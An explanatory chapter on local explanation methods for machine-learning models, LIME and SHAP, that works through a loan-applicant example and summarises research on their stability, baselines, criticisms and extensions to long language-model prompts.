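A student model can match 95% of a lender's decisions and still give the wrong reason for the decision an applicant asks about. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) instead trains a new student for each decision. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME as a method for explaining any classifier, since it needs only the model's outputs. The student only has to match the model on inputs close to the one being explained, so it can be a short weighted sum even when the model is a large neural network.

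### How LIME builds an explanation

1. The user describes the input as a list of parts that people can recognise, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. The parts of a text are its words. The parts of a photograph are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. LIME makes perturbations by switching off parts at random, which means deleting words or painting superpixels grey.
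3. It runs every perturbation through the model and records the score.
4. It gives each perturbation a weight, which is higher the closer the perturbation is to the original input.
5. It fits a weighted sum of the parts to the recorded scores. The coefficients of this sum are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$

where $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity and $L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the model $f$ near the input $x$:

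$L(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$

Here $z$ is a perturbation, $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros, and $D$ is its distance from the original. The kernel width $\sigma$ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. With a small width, only perturbations very close to the original get much weight.

The user also chooses $K$, the maximum number of parts in the explanation. Trying every set of $K$ parts would take too long, so LIME selects $K$ parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. It then refits the coefficients of those parts by ordinary least squares. In 2016, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction by 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 perturbations, but about ten minutes to explain one by an image network.

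The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so greying out one patch at a time cannot reveal that the tone matters.

### The refused loan applicant

The applicant from the first section has a missed payment (M), high debt (D) and a short time in the job (J), and scores 70. Suppose that switching off a feature changes it from yes to no, and that the squared distance is the number of features switched off. Then each feature switched off multiplies an input's weight by $w = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$. Only eight inputs are possible, so LIME can use all of them instead of a random sample. With $w = 1/3$, the best fit is 32.5 + 10M + 10D + 20J.

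| Switched off | Weight | Model's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 70 | 72.5 |
| M | 1/3 | 70 | 62.5 |
| D | 1/3 | 70 | 62.5 |
| J | 1/3 | 50 | 52.5 |
| M and D | 1/9 | 30 | 52.5 |
| M and J | 1/9 | 50 | 42.5 |
| D and J | 1/9 | 50 | 42.5 |
| all three | 1/27 | 10 | 32.5 |

J gets 20 points, exactly what it adds to the score. M has no single correct value, because it adds 40 points if D is off and nothing if D is on. D is off in a weighted share $w/(1+w)$ of the perturbations, so the coefficient of M is $40w/(1+w)$. D gets the same coefficient for the same reason.

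| $w$ | M | D | J | Fitted score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 1/3 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 72.5 |
| 1/9 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 70.4 |

One might hope to find the right width by checking which fit comes closest to the true score of 70. That would favour ever smaller widths, until M and D had almost no weight. This is a correct answer to the question "what happens if only the missed payment goes away?", but it would leave the applicant thinking that neither the payment nor the debt mattered. A large width answers a different question, about the average effect of M when D may be on or off. (One particular set of weights turns the coefficients into Shapley values, which the next section explains.)

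The number of features matters too. With $w = 1/3$ and $K = 1$, LIME would pick J because it is explaining the score, even though J is the one feature that never changes a decision. If LIME explained the decision instead, with 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "approve", J would get 0 and M and D would get 0.25 each. LIME accepts either output, so the user has to decide which one the applicant is asking about.

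A lender also should not use the fitted sum to tell the applicant how to get the loan. With M and D both off, the fitted score is 52.5, still a refusal, but the real model's score is 30, which is an approval.

### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models whose important features they knew. They trained small decision trees and logistic regressions to classify reviews of books and DVDs, using at most ten words for any review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A simpler method, which removed one word at a time, did much worse on the trees because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction.

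They then used the newsgroup collection mentioned earlier. A classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity was right 94.0% of the time on the collection's own test set. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. They also trained a version without many of these words and tested both classifiers on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

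| Classifier | Newsgroup test set | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by test accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier. Online workers with no training in machine learning were good at picking the better one after seeing explanations of both. In another experiment, workers marked words for removal over three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each. They removed about 200 words on average, and the resulting classifiers did better on the new pages.

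The researchers wrote that the fault was not evident from the raw data, which is probably true for someone reading messages one by one. But a count of words by class would have put "Posting" near the top of the list, because it appeared in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The count could not have shown whether the classifier used the word.

For these experiments, the team also had to decide which explanations to show, since nobody will read thousands. Their method, submodular pick, gives each word an importance

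$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$

where $W_{ij}$ is the coefficient of word $j$ in the explanation of message $i$. It then repeatedly picks the message whose explanation adds the most importance in words not yet shown. A second message about "Posting" adds nothing for that word, so the reader gets a varied set. Like the greedy choice of prototypes in MMD-critic, this achieves at least 63% of the best possible total, but here the guarantee needs no unusual conditions. Workers chose the better classifier more often with these messages than with random ones.

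In the best-known experiment, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow misclassified as a wolf and a wolf without snow misclassified as a husky. The students answered questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

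| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible reason | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped the students notice the snow, although nearly half had already suspected it. The drop in trust is harder to interpret because every student saw the same bad classifier, so the experiment cannot show whether LIME helps people tell good classifiers from bad ones or just makes them more sceptical. There was also no group that looked at the photographs a second time without the explanations.

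### Why two runs can disagree

LIME chooses its perturbations at random, so running it twice on the same input can give two different explanations. The problem can be severe for photographs. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) compared the 20 most important superpixels from repeated runs. With the default width and more than 2,000 perturbations, the overlap was about 0.4 on a scale where 1 means identical lists, which corresponds to sharing only 11 or 12 of the 20 superpixels.

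They trace this to the weights. The default width for images is 0.25, so switching off a single superpixel multiplies the weight by $e^{-16}$, or about one ten-millionth. In a photograph with 20 superpixels, only about 2 in 100,000 random perturbations leave at least 19 of them on, so nearly all the perturbations have almost no weight. The standard software also adds a small penalty for large coefficients. With so little weight on the data, this penalty dominates and pushes every coefficient towards zero.

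They fix this by building the weights into the sampling. The program switches off each part with probability $w/(1+w)$ and counts every perturbation equally, instead of switching off half the parts and then ignoring most of the results. With enough perturbations the two procedures give the same answer, but the new one needed only 200 to 400 to give a stable answer. To get a useful explanation, a user would also have to increase the width, because at the default width the same formula would switch off a given superpixel only about once in nine million perturbations, far too rarely to learn anything about it.

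LIME's explanations usually vary less between runs on tabular data. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict from census records whether people earned more than $50,000, then ran LIME five times for each of 120 people. With 5,000 perturbations, the typical correlation between the feature rankings from two runs was 0.944, and the top three features were usually the same.

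A stable explanation can still fit badly. In Patel's experiment, the weighted sum typically accounted for only 54.5% of the variation in the forest's output near the person, and for less than half in a fifth of the explanations. For the loan applicant with $w = 1/3$, the figure is 67%. The software can report this percentage, which is worth checking before reading the coefficients.

Patel also rounded people's ages into a few bands before passing them to the forest. In four of six versions, this changed LIME's coefficient for age no more than rerunning LIME did. Testing whether a change to the data or the model has affected an explanation therefore requires first measuring how much the explanation varies between runs on the same data and model.

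### What LIME measures when the sampling noise is gone

More perturbations reduce the noise, but the explanation can still converge to an odd result. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived this result in *Explaining the Explainer* for models that are themselves weighted sums, which should be easy to explain with LIME. Each coefficient is proportional to the feature's real effect, as it should be, and features the model ignores get zero.

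However, the proportions can differ between features. In one test, the model was $10x_1 - 10x_2$, so both features had effects of the same size. With a width of 1, LIME gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

This analysis used slightly different weights from the standard software. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the same researchers studied the software's default settings for tables, which divide each feature into four bins with equal numbers of records. A coefficient then describes the effect of being in one bin rather than the others. For a weighted sum, it equals the feature's real effect per unit multiplied by

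$\dfrac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b=1}^{p}(\mu_{*} - \mu_b)$

where $p$ is the number of bins, $\mu_b$ is the average value in bin $b$, and $\mu_*$ is the average in the bin that contains the input.

Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and its value in the input is 1. With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The value falls in the third bin, and the formula gives (10 + 5 + 0 − 5)/3, or about 3.3. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The value falls in the middle bin, and the formula gives (8 + 4 + 0 − 4 − 8)/4 = 0. Going from four bins to five therefore removes the feature from the explanation, no matter how strongly the model depends on it.

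Inputs of 0.1 and 4.9 also get the same explanation because they share a bin, while 0.1 and −0.1 fall in different bins and get coefficients with opposite signs. A positive coefficient means that values in this bin give a higher score than values outside it, so a reader who takes it to mean "raising this feature raises the score" will sometimes be wrong.

For a weighted sum, the default method gives the same coefficients at any width, just as J kept its 20 points. For other models, the width can change a coefficient's sign, as it did for a model trained on wine data. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large width and as many perturbations as possible, and consider the default width for tables satisfactory.

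Following that advice avoids vanishing coefficients but makes the explanation less local. At the default width for tables, a perturbation that differs from the input in every feature still has at least 40% of the weight of one that matches it in every feature. The default neighbourhood is therefore too broad for tables and far too narrow for photographs.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) also find that LIME gives sensible results for simple models, such as weighted sums of words or detectors of basic shapes. Neither paper shows that it does so for the large networks people most want to explain.

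### Applicants who could not exist

LIME switches features on and off independently, even if they nearly always occur together. With $w = 1$, half of the perturbations of the loan applicant have exactly one of M and D, compared with 10% of past applicants. This does no harm here, because the lender's rule works equally well for all of them. But a model trained on real records may behave erratically on combinations missing from those records, and LIME will include that behaviour in its explanation.

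Upadhyay, Isahagian and colleagues (2021), in *Extending LIME for Business Process Automation*, simulated an extreme case in which a loan model used two features, credit and risk, with a correlation of −0.9. The model made correct decisions for realistic applicants and random decisions for all others. The correct LIME coefficients were all 1 or −1. Drawing LIME's perturbations from the realistic distribution reduced the average coefficient error from 0.95 to 0.76 for credit and from 0.99 to 0.78 for risk. The errors were still large and varied widely between trials, so realistic sampling helped at best moderately, even in a simulation built to show the problem.

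### Choosing among the variants

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys nearly 50 variants of LIME. It sorts them by the step they change and by the problem they address: explanations that are not local enough, fit badly, are hard to read, vary between runs or take too long. These problems are connected. For example, using more perturbations makes LIME more stable but slower.

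| Variant | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| S-LIME | Runs disagree | Uses a statistical test to decide how many perturbations are enough |
| DLIME | Runs disagree | Uses similar training records instead of random perturbations |
| OptiLIME | Width is hard to choose | Searches for a width that balances stability and fit |
| LIMEtree | A weighted sum fits badly | Fits a regression tree |
| DSEG-LIME | Superpixels do not match objects | Divides photographs with a modern segmentation model |
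| Anchors | Coefficients are hard to read | Gives an if–then rule |

Each method has drawbacks. DLIME needs access to training data, and *OptiLIME* (2020) notes that such methods can fit badly where there are few records. *S-LIME* (2021) makes the runs agree but cannot correct a badly chosen width. More perturbations only bring LIME closer to the answer for that width.

Anchors, a method from the inventors of LIME, suits the loan example well. It could produce the rule "if the applicant has missed a payment, refuse", which holds whatever the values of D and J. The rule "if the applicant has high debt, refuse" is equally valid. Together, the two rules show why fixing one problem would not have helped, which no set of three coefficients can show.

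A small tree could also reproduce the loan rule exactly, and recent papers have tried trees and other replacements for LIME's weighted sum. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses a nonlinear model and samples closer to the input. Its method had lower errors than LIME on diabetes and wine data. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a type of tree, and notes that the replacement has to be simple enough to read but flexible enough to follow the original model. *Regional Explanations* (2026) finds that LIME still has difficulty identifying the important features when a model follows different rules in different regions of the data.

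Knab and colleagues suggest choosing a LIME variant first by data type, since many variants handle only one type, such as tables, images or sound, and then by the problem it addresses. About half the methods have no public code, which narrows the choice. Many studies compare their variant only with the original LIME, so there is little evidence about which variant is best. For a table with a few features, it seems reasonable to start with the original, run it several times at several widths, and switch to a variant only if the results disagree or fit badly.

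Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution depends on assumptions and that researchers should report them, including what counted as a nearby input. For the loan applicant, "the missed payment added 10 points" is incomplete. A full report would add that LIME explained the score rather than the decision, that switching off a feature meant changing it to "no", and that each change cut the altered input's weight to a third.

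## Dividing a prediction among its inputs with SHAP

LIME's coefficients do not have to add up to the score they explain. With a weight of 1/3, they gave a fitted score of 72.5 to a loan applicant who actually scored 70. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) gives each feature a share of the prediction, called its credit here. The credits always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a baseline, which represents the features being absent.

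### Averaging over orders of arrival

The rule for dividing the score comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to work out what taking part in a game is worth to each player. For example, business partners may earn more together than apart. If they join one at a time, each partner's contribution is how much total earnings rise when that partner joins. A partner's Shapley value is the average of these contributions over every possible joining order.

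For a model, the players are the features. Features that have joined take the applicant's values, and the others keep their baseline values. Suppose the baseline applicant has no missed payment (M), no high debt (D) and no short time in the job (J), and scores 10.

| Order | M adds | D adds | J adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, J | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| M, J, D | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| J, M, D | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| D, M, J | 0 | 40 | 20 |
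| D, J, M | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| J, D, M | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 20 | 20 |

M adds 40 points if it joins before D and nothing if it joins after. The three credits add up to 60, which is 70 minus 10.

In general, if $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in the set $S$ have joined, the credit of feature $i$ among $n$ features is

$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \dfrac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$

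The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ join before $i$. For M, it is 1/3 when neither D nor J has joined, 1/6 when only D has, 1/6 when only J has, and 1/3 when both have.

No other rule meets all four of these requirements:

- The credits add up to the whole difference from the baseline.
- Two features that always add the same amount get the same credit.
- A feature that never adds anything gets no credit.
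- If a score is the sum of two other scores, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits for those two.

The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists only three axioms because it combines two of these. Shapley also assumed that the players cooperate and can transfer the payoff to one another. Features do neither, so applying the rule to a model requires a separate reason to think that the axioms make a good explanation.

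### Lundberg and Lee's argument for SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, offered such a reason. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature. They then required three properties. The starting value and the feature numbers must add up to the prediction, and an absent feature must get zero. Under the third property, consistency, a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. For a given definition of "absent", only Shapley values have all three properties.

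They also checked whether people divide credit the way SHAP does. In one puzzle, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, but 2 for a patient with both. Fever adds 5 if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is 1, and so is the cough's. In another, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5, a dollar for each correct answer by the best of them. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The most common answers, from 30 people for the first puzzle and 52 for the second, were much closer to SHAP's than to those of the other methods. This suggests that people find the division fair when a puzzle has two or three inputs, but it is little evidence of whether SHAP helps them understand a model with hundreds.

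### What stands in for an absent feature

A fixed baseline compares the applicant with one other person, real or imagined. SHAP users more often average over a set of past records, called background data. With all 1,000 past applicants as the baseline, the starting score is their average, 26. Giving all of them a short time in the job raises the average to 40, so J gets 14. Giving them all a missed payment raises it from 26 to 56, and adding high debt after that changes nothing. M adds 30 if it is added before D and nothing if it is added after, so M and D get 15 each. The total is 44, or 70 minus 26.

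Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compare eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in what replaces an absent feature. (A later section covers their tests with fraud analysts.) For the refused applicant, they give these results:

| Version | What replaces an absent feature | Starting score | M | D | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | "No" | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
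| Mean baseline | The column's average | – | – | – | – |
| Uniform | Any possible value, all equally likely | 50 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Marginal | Values taken together from one past applicant | 26 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Joint-marginal | Each value from a different past applicant | 30.4 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 14 |
| Conditional | Values from past applicants who match on the features present | 26 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from past applicants with a chosen output, here approval | 16 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
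| Search counterfactual | Values from altered copies of the applicant with a chosen output, here approval after the fewest changes | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The mean baseline has no result because the loan rule cannot accept 0.2 missed payments as an input. Across the other baselines, J ranges from the most important feature to one with no credit, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. Each baseline suits a different question. Approved applicants are a sensible baseline if the applicant asks why the lender approved other people, while all past applicants are sensible if a manager asks why this score is unusually high.

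### Estimating the credits with KernelSHAP

An exact calculation needs the score for every set of features. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 sets, and averaging each one over 1,000 past applicants takes about a billion runs of the model. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, runs a sample of the sets instead and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does. The weight of a set $S$ is

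$\pi(S) = \dfrac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$

where $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set containing one feature has a weight of 0.1 and a set containing five has about 0.0014. Very small and very large sets get the most weight because they show most clearly what one feature does alone or what its absence changes. For the empty set and the full set the formula divides by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight, so the sum has to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the applicant.

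With three features, the six remaining sets all have the same weight, 1/3. LIME with equal weights also gave M, D and J 20 points each, but its fitted score for the applicant was 80. KernelSHAP's sum is 10 + 20M + 20D + 20J, which gives the correct 70. Like LIME's sum, it is wrong elsewhere. Without the missed payment, it predicts 50 but the model's score stays at 70, so M's credit of 20 does not mean that removing the missed payment would lower the applicant's score by 20 points.

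Fitting the sum to every set takes on the order of $2^n + n^3$ steps, so with more than a few features the program has to sample sets, and the accuracy depends on which ones it samples. With ten features, KernelSHAP draws sets of size one nearly three times as often as sets of size five. Musco and Witter (2024) introduced Leverage SHAP in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. It draws every size equally often, since the definition of a Shapley value weights all sizes equally, and then corrects the weights. They proved that a number of runs roughly proportional to $n \log n$ is enough for a good estimate. The guarantee is weaker when a weighted sum fits the model badly, which happens when features interact strongly.

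They compared the methods on eight datasets, using models made of decision trees so that they could calculate the true credits. These are the average squared errors, relative to the size of the credits, for four of the datasets with ten runs per feature:

| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | Optimised KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Adult | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
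| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

Across all eight, Leverage SHAP roughly halved the error of the optimised version in the standard software. Both methods pair each set with its opposite, for example M alone with D and J together. In Musco and Witter's tests, the pairing by itself cut Leverage SHAP's error to about a quarter or less. Researchers have since proved guarantees for KernelSHAP too.

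A company that needs an explanation within milliseconds can train a separate network to output the credits directly, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did. Most of the computation then happens once, during training, but the network's errors carry over into the explanations. DeepSHAP, a faster method for neural networks, builds on DeepLIFT, the subject of the next section.

### Exact credits for decision trees

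Models made of decision trees don't require sampling. TreeSHAP, from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), relies on many sets of features leading to the same end points. As it moves down a tree, it tracks what proportion of all the sets would reach each branch, so it handles them all in one pass instead of one at a time.

The running time is on the order of $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of end points in a tree and $D$ the depth. For 100 trees with 16 end points and a depth of 4, that is about 25,600 steps, however many features the dataset has. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces $D^2$ to $D$, which matters mostly for deep trees.

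When a feature is absent, the original algorithm follows both branches of any split on that feature and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. Suppose a tree for the loan rule splits first on M and then, on the "no" branch, on D. With neither feature present, 20% of applicants take the "yes" branch for M and get 40 points. Of the other 80%, 6.25% have high debt and also get 40 points. The average is 8 + 2 = 10 points, which is correct because a quarter of past applicants get 40.

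This shortcut can make the credits depend on how the tree is arranged. An applicant with high debt, no missed payment and a long-held job scores 50. If the tree tests M first, D gets 33.75 and M gets −3.75. If it tests D first, D gets 31 and M gets −1. Both trees give every applicant the same score, so neither set of credits can be the only correct description of the rule. TreeSHAP also has an interventional setting, which replaces absent features with values from background data and gives D 31 and M −1 for both trees.

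### Breaking or keeping the links between features

The two sets of credits for that applicant come from two ways of handling linked features. The marginal version ignores the links. To fill in a missing debt value for someone with no missed payment, it draws from all past applicants, 20% of whom have high debt. The conditional version keeps the links by drawing only from applicants with no missed payment, 6.25% of whom have high debt. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree in general only if the features are independent. The two versions agree for the refused applicant with M, D and J because either M or D alone guarantees the 40 points.

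The two versions differ most on Z, the probation column that always equals J and that the lender's model ignores. The marginal version gives J 14 points and Z none, because changing Z never changes a score. The conditional version gives them 7 each. Learning that someone is on probation also tells you they have a new job, so whichever of J and Z is added first contributes 14 points and the other contributes none.

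Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. Because these are hard to estimate, KernelSHAP assumes that features are independent and approximates them with marginal averages. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages in the first place.

They distinguish facts about a person from the numbers someone types into a program. A new job leads to probation in the world, but J and Z are separate inputs to the program, and anyone can change one without changing the other. The inputs cause the output, so the effect of an input is whatever happens to the output when someone sets that input by hand and leaves the rest alone. The other inputs should therefore keep their usual distribution, including their links with one another, but should not adjust to the value that was set.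 The marginal version of SHAP does exactly this, so on this view, estimating the conditional averages more accurately would make SHAP worse.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose. They recommend the marginal version for explaining a model, such as one a bank uses, and the conditional version for learning about the world from data.

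For the bank, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by credit and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. But this result was nearly guaranteed. In a model that adds up its features, the marginal credit of a feature is

$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$

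where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient, $x_i$ its value and $\mu_i$ its average. That is exactly how far the sum moves when someone sets the feature to its average. The test confirms that marginal credits describe such a model well, but it would not carry over to the loan rule, where removing M alone changes nothing.

To test credits as a way to learn about the world, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted the lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, so a marginal credit of zero could mean only that the model had picked a correlated gene instead. Ranking genes by conditional credit recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal credit. The elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated genes, solved part of this problem in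 the model itself, so a researcher could use it and keep the marginal credits.

Conditional credits may also help reveal indirect discrimination. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicted deaths in a health survey, but it still received conditional credit because it was correlated with features the model used. An auditor might want to know whether a protected trait receives credit in the same way. But J and Z would still get 7 each if the model used Z and ignored J, so a conditional credit can give reason to suspect discrimination but doesn't show which features the model uses.

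*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) divides a prediction according to what would happen if a fact about the person changed and its consequences followed. If a model used only Z, a new job would still raise the score by putting the person on probation, so J and Z would get 7 each. If the model used only J, as the lender's does, J would get all 14, because putting someone on probation does not make their job new. This is closer to what an applicant may want to know, but someone has to specify which facts cause which.

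Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about how to explain what the lender's model does, because an explanation that gives half the credit to a column the model ignores describes the records more than the model. Users need to check their software's settings to see which version it uses, because both are called "SHAP".

### Kumar and colleagues' objections

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two versions a catch-22.

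They object to the conditional version because the credits depend on which columns someone decides to count. Suppose the loan records contain a second copy of D under another name. M, D and the copy would each guarantee the 40 points, so whichever joined first would add 30 and the other two would add nothing. Each would get a credit of 10. Copying the debt column would lower the missed payment's credit from 15 to 10 and raise the total for debt from 15 to 20, without changing any score. Two auditors could therefore report different amounts of influence for a sensitive feature just because one removed a duplicate column.

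The marginal version avoids this but, like LIME, it runs the model on people who could not exist, such as someone on probation in a job held for ten years. The scores for those people affect the credits, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues on models that discriminate against real people but not on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP creates, so the explanation looks fair.

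One proposed remedy uses only orders in which causes join before their effects, so J would always join before Z and get all 14 points. This drops the requirement to treat equivalent features equally, and Kumar and colleagues object that the credits then depend heavily on what the user already believes about causes.

Chen and colleagues reply that having two versions is not a flaw if each has a use. This answers the charge that SHAP is incoherent, but either version can still mislead. Artificial inputs remain a problem even when the marginal version is the right choice in principle. A user can reduce the problem by removing duplicate columns before training or by treating closely linked features as one player. In the loan example, M and D would get 30 points as a single player, and the user would not have to decide how to divide them.

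### Irrelevant features that get the credit

The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues argue that even exact SHAP values can rank features wrongly. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases in which a relevant feature gets no credit and an irrelevant one gets some. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables.

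Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features, A and B:

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 1.5 |
| no | no | −0.5 |

For the input with both features, A guarantees an output of 1 and B makes no difference. Yet if all four inputs are equally common, SHAP assigns 0 to A and 0.25 to B. The average output is 0.75. Fixing A first raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Fixing B first raises it to 1.25, and fixing A then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. A's two contributions cancel out. The group has found similar cases for continuous functions, so the problem is not limited to small tables.

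The calculation correctly explains why the output is 1 rather than the average, 0.75. In that explanation, a credit of zero for A means that its positive and negative contributions balance. Many readers would take the zero to mean that A does not matter, which is badly wrong. The proofs show that such cases exist, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves how often they occur to future research.

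Létoffé and colleagues propose to keep Shapley's formula but change what the features are dividing:

$v(S) = 1$ if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

A feature's corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. For the lender's decision, M and D each guarantee a refusal on their own, so each gets 1/2 and J gets 0. The applicant can learn something useful from these scores that the original credits for the score do not show.

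However, the user has to decide what counts as the same prediction. If the score must stay at exactly 70, J and either M or D are necessary, so J gets 2/3 and M and D get 1/6 each. If any score within 20 points counts as the same, the result is again 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The corrected scores don't require choosing an average, but they are sensitive to this tolerance.

They also ignore how much a feature changes the score, because a set of features either guarantees the prediction or does not. For large models, checking a guarantee over every possible input is too slow, so the group's tool, nuSHAP, checks only a sample, and the guarantee covers only the inputs in that sample.

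The group compared the five top-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure that is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The average ranged from 0.84 for measurements of iris flowers to 0.0 for images of handwritten digits. nuSHAP was faster on the digits, taking 49 seconds per image compared with 281 for SHAP, but slower on the smallest datasets. The researchers conclude that scientists should reassess the main findings of the many studies that relied on SHAP. Their comparison shows that the two tools measure different things in practice, but it cannot show that SHAP was wrong for the purposes of those studies. A good study to reassess first would be one that used SHAP to decide which features a model could do without.

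### Explaining answers to long prompts

The same approach works for a language model if the parts of a prompt are the players. The user chooses an answer to explain, removes some words, sentences or documents from the prompt, and measures how likely the model is to give that same answer without them. Repeating this with different parts missing shows how much each part contributed.

The method is slow when a prompt has many parts. At ten runs per part, a prompt of 1,000 words needs 10,000 runs, which take nearly three hours at one second each. Dividing the same prompt into 50 sentences reduces this to 500 runs and about eight minutes, but the result cannot show which word in a sentence mattered.

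Single credits also hide how parts work together. A question may need one fact from each of two documents, so that neither document is any use alone. The loan rule has an interaction too, because the effect of M depends on D. Let $m$, $d$ and $j$ each be −1 if the feature is present and 1 if it is absent. The lender's score is then

$50 - 10m - 10d - 10j - 10md$

The last term is the interaction. If another lender added 20 points for each of the three features, its score would be $40 - 10m - 10d - 10j$, and SHAP would still give M, D and J 20 points each. But without the missed payment, the applicant's score would fall to 50 at that lender and stay at 70 at the first. Because the Shapley values are the same for both lenders, an explanation must also include the interaction to show this difference.

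A prompt with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three, far too many to test one by one. Earlier methods for finding interactions could handle only about 20 parts. SPEX, which Justin Kang and colleagues published in 2025, can handle about 1,000 because it assumes that only a few interactions matter. The loan formula, for example, has five of eight possible terms. If the lender added 20 columns that the model ignored, there would be more than eight million possible terms, but the formula would still have only five.

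SPEX chooses which parts to remove so that the many possible terms combine into far fewer sums. To work out which terms are in each sum, it uses a technique for correcting errors in digital messages. On long texts, it predicted the model's outputs for altered prompts up to 20% more accurately than methods that give each part a single number. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different passages, the interactions it found agreed with the passages people had marked as necessary.

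SPEX still needs tens of thousands of runs for one explanation, while its successor, ProxySPEX (2025), needs about a tenth as many. ProxySPEX relies on the observation that when a group of parts matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too, just as M and D each have their own term in the loan formula. It runs the language model on randomly altered prompts, trains decision trees to predict the results, and extracts the important interactions from the trees. It still outperformed methods without interactions by about 20%, and its results can also be converted into approximate Shapley values.

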